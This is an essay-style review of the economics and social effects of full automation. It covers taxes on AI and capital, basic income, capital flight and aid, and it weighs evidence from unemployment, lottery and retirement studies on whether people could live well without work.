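| Tax the use of AI | It could raise money early on | AI software may eventually earn a tiny share of income |
| Tax large inheritances | It probably discourages saving less than other capital taxes | It raises little if owners live for centuries |

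The review's criticism of taxes on AI use depends on competition between AI companies. If one company had by far the best model, it could keep charging high prices, and the tax would keep raising money.

No country has a permanent universal basic income. Trials have generally found that people work only slightly less when they receive a basic income, and how much people work would hardly matter after full automation. The payment would have to rise with the economy. If it starts at a quarter of the average income and stays fixed while the economy grows by 15% a year, it falls to about 1.5% of the average after 20 years. Recipients could still buy as many machine-made goods, but richer people would outbid them for land.

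A land tax could help with this problem, because revenue would rise with rents. Trammell and Patel reject it as a way to limit inequality, since natural resources earn only about 5% of income. But if the economy grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of today's output. In the United States, the government could then pay every adult today's median income, if it could collect almost all of that 5%. So a land tax might keep people comfortable even though it left the richest owners almost as rich as before.

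Taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, because machines would build more machines and saving would drive growth directly. Suppose capital earns 25% a year and owners reinvest 80% of what they have left after tax. Without a tax, the economy grows by 20% a year. A 20% tax on those earnings reduces growth to 16% if the people who receive the proceeds spend them all. After 20 years, the economy is 19 times its original size, about half as large as it would have been without the tax. Accepting that loss to keep everyone else alive seems reasonable.

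Shares of capital would give people more than an income, but only if people kept the shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them for very little. The review therefore proposes that people not be allowed to sell or accumulate their basic shares. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest limiting how much poor people could spend each year, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount so that their fortunes grow more slowly.

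Timing is a problem for all taxes on capital. Albrecht points out that while production still needs workers, taxing capital leaves them with fewer machines, so their wages fall. If governments wait until labour is worthless, the tax no longer hurts workers, but by then workers may not have enough power to demand it. Governments could avoid part of this problem by buying shares at market prices now, since that wouldn't make investment less profitable.

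### Why capital would be harder to tax

Capital is already easier to move than people, and Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make it easier still. Owners can move capital by not replacing a factory when it wears out and building the next one elsewhere. They could do this much faster if returns were high.

Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its taxes, and owners then put all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country has twice as much capital as the first after about eight years. If it earns 25%, this takes less than two years. Rapid obsolescence would speed this up, since AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with the 5% to 10% that was once normal for capital.

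The second reason is that machines wouldn't need local workers, so owners could build a factory in an empty desert. The third is that owners might eventually be able to build at sea or in space, outside any country's territory.

Rich countries can pressure tax havens. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. A tax haven today can't become very powerful without a large population. But after full automation, one that attracted most of the world's machines could outgrow every country that wanted to punish it.

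Some taxes would be harder to escape. The review mentions a proposal to base companies' contributions on what they sell in each country. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an untested system that would tax AI partly according to where people use it. Both would work well while companies needed local customers, but less well once they sold mostly to other automated companies. In the early years, a few governments could also jointly control the supply of advanced chips, because very few companies can make them.

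### Countries without AI companies

A country that owned no AI companies and few machines would have much less to tax. According to the review, it makes no difference to the country's citizens whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves. Inequality within the country might even fall, but only because the income had gone elsewhere. Boix adds that losing factories to rich countries could weaken poorer countries' democracies.

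They would then depend on foreign aid. Paying $3,000 a year to four billion people would take only about 1% of a world economy ten times as large as today's, but rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in aid in 2024, and several have cut it since. The optimists' best evidence is that welfare has grown for a century within countries. Nothing comparable has happened between countries, so that evidence doesn't apply to most of humanity.

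### What would settle the question

Laws that governments pass while they still need workers would be the best early evidence of whether they would share wealth afterwards. A permanent right to a share of capital income would be more convincing than a payment that politicians set each year, especially if the right survived a recession and a change of government. Rules on who commands robot police would matter just as much, because any right to income depends on the people or machines that enforce it.

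Researchers could also watch what happens to benefits as labour's share of income falls. If support for people who don't work keeps pace with a booming economy, even where those people have become less useful, the optimists' case will be much stronger. A shortage of money wouldn't explain cuts made while revenue from AI is rising, and such cuts would be especially worrying in countries with free elections.

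Good results in the first few years wouldn't show that the optimists are right, because Leicht also expects institutions to work well at first. By the time support began to shrink, people might no longer be able to restore it. He concludes that even someone who mostly believes the optimists should want strong protections in place before full automation. This seems right, because the protections would be a far smaller burden than finding out too late that people needed them.

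## Whether people would live well without work

Even with a secure income and AI that followed instructions, people might have nothing worth doing and so lose what makes life worth living. No society has been both comfortable and without work, so the evidence comes from people who don't work today or could afford not to.

A dismissed factory worker loses a job, most of an income and often other people's respect, while a lottery winner who resigns loses only the job. Both still live in a world where people need human help, so what is true of them may not be true of everyone after full automation.

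| | Paid job | Income | Status | Usefulness to others | Need for effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed worker | Lost | Mostly lost | Often lost | Partly kept | Kept |
| Pensioner | Given up | Lower but secure | Kept | Partly kept | Kept |
| Large lottery winner | Usually kept | Much higher | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Person in a basic-income trial | Usually kept | Higher | Kept | Kept | Kept |
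| Anyone after full automation | Usually lost | Depends on sharing | Uncertain | Mostly lost outside personal relationships | Much reduced |

### From Keynes to Bostrom

During the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century (*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, 1930). People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to live well without having to struggle. Keynes feared a general nervous breakdown, because people had evolved and been trained to strive. He thought most rich people with no duties or ties had already failed to solve this problem.

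Keynes's remedy was to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, but full automation would leave no necessary work to share. British incomes have risen roughly fivefold since 1930, yet full-time employees still work more than 35 hours a week. Perhaps they like working, or perhaps, as Keynes also noted, the desire to be better off than other people has no limit.

Hannah Arendt was gloomier. In *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958), she described the prospect of "a society of labourers without labour" and thought nothing could be worse. Freedom from labour used to be the privilege of a few, who spent it on activities they considered higher, such as politics. Arendt thought modern society had come to treat even a king's duties as a job, and she feared that people would win their freedom after forgetting the higher activities that made it worth having. But her argument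 is about a culture that could change, and children who never expected to have jobs might not miss them.

The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of paid work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that even people who enjoy their jobs work within a bad system that consumes their time and attention and gives employers too much power over them. But machines that could end work would also take over scientific discovery and much of the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives purpose. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) considers two responses. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, or retreat into games and other pursuits they choose themselves. Danaher prefers the second, partly because people who successfully merged with machines might end up working again.

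He borrows Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it with a club. Carpentry would become a game in this sense once nobody needed handmade tables, and carpenters could work as carefully as they liked without having to sell anything.

Many people would still think that curing a disease is worth more than a good round of golf. Danaher replies that people may have a duty to step aside when machines do important things better. If self-driving cars are safer, someone who insists on driving puts others at risk. That is a good reason to let machines take over, but it doesn't show that the former drivers and doctors would feel fulfilled.

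In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's 2024 review, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly shallow problem, one that a culture could solve by teaching people to enjoy art, sport and conversation. He sees a deeper problem in that effort would be pointless even in private life. Tiny machines could keep you fit while you slept, and AI could put a new language straight into your brain. Work could be fully automated before such technology exists, so people might have a long time to get used to life without jobs before they faced the deeper problem.

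Bostrom is still optimistic. He expects lives without work to contain far more pleasure and beauty than ours, and AI could set people suitable challenges. On one leading theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people could no longer do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom never shows how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning.

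### What happens to people who lose their jobs

The most famous study of unemployment began as a plan to study leisure. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the Austrian socialist leader Otto Bauer told the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld that studying leisure during mass unemployment was a stupid idea. Lazarsfeld's team instead studied Marienthal, a village of 1,486 people near Vienna whose textile factory had closed.

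Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) studied unemployment in an Austrian village, using time sheets, meal records, life histories and files on all 478 families. The unemployed had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, although borrowing had become free. Sundays came to feel like any other day. When the researchers asked men for their occupation, 52% wrote "unemployed".

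But these families were very poor. Household income had fallen to about a quarter of its previous level, and the families' mood closely followed their remaining income. The most resilient families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, and the apathetic ones had 19. Some activities also recovered after the initial shock. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930. Marienthal is therefore better evidence about sudden poverty and hopelessness than about leisure.

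Marienthal wasn't quite a society without work, either. The book calls the community totally unemployed, but according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, about half the workers had no job and about three quarters of families were affected. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that people would despair sooner in places where their neighbours still had jobs.

In 2003, Andrew Clark used seven years of British survey data, which followed the same people over time, and found that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner or many people in the region were also out of work. If nobody had a job, being without one might carry no shame.

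Unemployment does a lot of harm in today's societies. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs. On average it never fully recovered, even after they found new jobs. But another German study, by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, asked people how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their days were about as pleasant on average, because they spent more time on things they enjoyed. People in a society without work might similarly enjoy their days without feeling proud of their lives.

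Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they officially retired. They had no more to do than before, but people no longer expected them to have a job. Those who retired from a job showed little change on average. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the optimists, because it suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects.

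### What a guaranteed job adds

In October 2020, the municipality that includes Marienthal began offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a long time. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched similar participants in pairs and chose at random which would start first. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reports that almost everyone accepted. Their days had more structure, they saw more people and they felt more useful and respected. Their incomes rose by only €153 a month, so money probably doesn't explain all of these improvements. Lehner (2023) found that the gains largely lasted, though physical health didn't improve.

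So for some people, a job provides things that a small payment doesn't. But Kasy and Lehner found that people still waiting for their jobs already felt happier, more respected and more included than similar people in other towns. The promise of a place in society seems to have provided part of the benefit before they had done any work.

A government could keep offering such jobs after full automation. But workers would find it harder to feel useful if everyone knew that a machine could do the work better and that the jobs existed for their sake.

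### What happens to people who get money or retire

In a German trial, people chosen at random received €1,200 a month for three years. According to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, their mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved a lot, and some of the gains outlasted the payments. They slept more and spent more time with friends. But they kept working about as much as before, so the trial only shows that extra money helps people who have jobs. Recent American and Canadian trials found weaker or no effects on mental health.

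Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared big winners with similar players who had won little or nothing. The big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference didn't fade over time, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Most of the winners also kept working. In related research, a $100,000 prize reduced the winner's yearly earnings by only about $1,100.

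These results are good evidence that wealth doesn't usually ruin people, but they don't show what happens when work disappears. A winner who gets bored can go back to work, and the people around them still have jobs.

Retirement is closer to life without work, since pensioners stop working. Most seem to cope well, but the evidence on their mental abilities is less reassuring. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the United States, England and 11 other European countries in 2010, using differences in pension rules to separate the effect of retiring from that of poor health. They found that early retirement made people in their early sixties perform worse on memory tests. Later studies have had mixed results.

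A better test would be to give everyone in a town enough to live on for life and see how they fared if most of them stopped working. Researchers would need to follow the children too, because they would be the first to grow up without expecting to need a job. Even then, anyone who felt useless could find work in the next town.

### Aristocrats, children and pensioners

Optimists can point to many people who live well without wages. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a hypothetical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog and spends the evening with a Jane Austen novel. His life isn't the most exciting, but he is probably happy. Children play all day without feeling superfluous. Bertrand Russell even credited the leisured classes with nearly all the advances of civilisation.

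Critics can answer that other people still needed these groups. Aristocrats ran estates, sat in parliament and led armies. Parents raise children partly to become adults others can rely on, and pensioners look after grandchildren and remember decades of useful work. After full automation, a child might grow up without ever being needed in these ways.

The answer has some force, but it proves less than it seems to. A six-year-old's enjoyment of building a den doesn't depend on her future usefulness to the economy. Some severely disabled people will never do paid work, and their families don't love them any less for it.

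The value of friendship and family life also depends on who provides them. You wouldn't normally replace a friend because someone else told better jokes. Bostrom calls one of his defences against futility "sociocultural entanglement", and The Independent gives the example of making a present by hand for someone you care about. You might value a scarf because your grandmother knitted it, even if a machine could make a better one. People could remain useful to each other as long as they still wanted each other's company.

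Games might lose some of their appeal. Astral Codex Ten argues that weightlifting would be dull if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would ever lift. Chess is a partial counterexample, because it is more popular than ever even though computers surpassed the best human players in the late 1990s. But today's chess players also have other things in their lives that matter to someone, and it's unclear whether games alone would be enough for a good life.

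### Whether comfort could lead to decline

The human population could also shrink without anyone harming people. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. In South Korea the average was about 0.75 in 2024. If the worldwide average fell to 1.4 and stayed there, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become about 140 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

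This decline began long before AI could have caused it, and full automation could raise or lower birth rates. Parents would have more time and wouldn't have to choose between a child and a career, but they might also find other activities more entertaining than raising children. Research on Swedish lottery winners found that men who won large prizes had more children, while women showed no clear change. But the money may just have made those men more attractive than their rivals, an advantage that not all men could gain at once.

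Extinction through low births would also require every group to keep having too few children for many centuries. Some religious communities still have large families, and if their descendants kept having large families, they would make up a growing share of the population. Machines would remove one of the main problems of a shrinking population, a shortage of workers to support the old.

AI companions could make people less interested in one another. In a four-week experiment in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use a chatbot every day. Those who used it most were lonelier and saw other people less, but they had chosen how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Their experiments lasted a week at most, so they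 don't show whether people would still bother to make human friends after twenty years with AI companions.

About half a million young people in Japan live as hikikomori, shut away at home with food and entertainment. Danaher cites researchers who partly blame the pressure of Japanese schools and workplaces. If those researchers are right, a world without work might bring some hikikomori back out, so their isolation may not show that comfort without work leads to decline.
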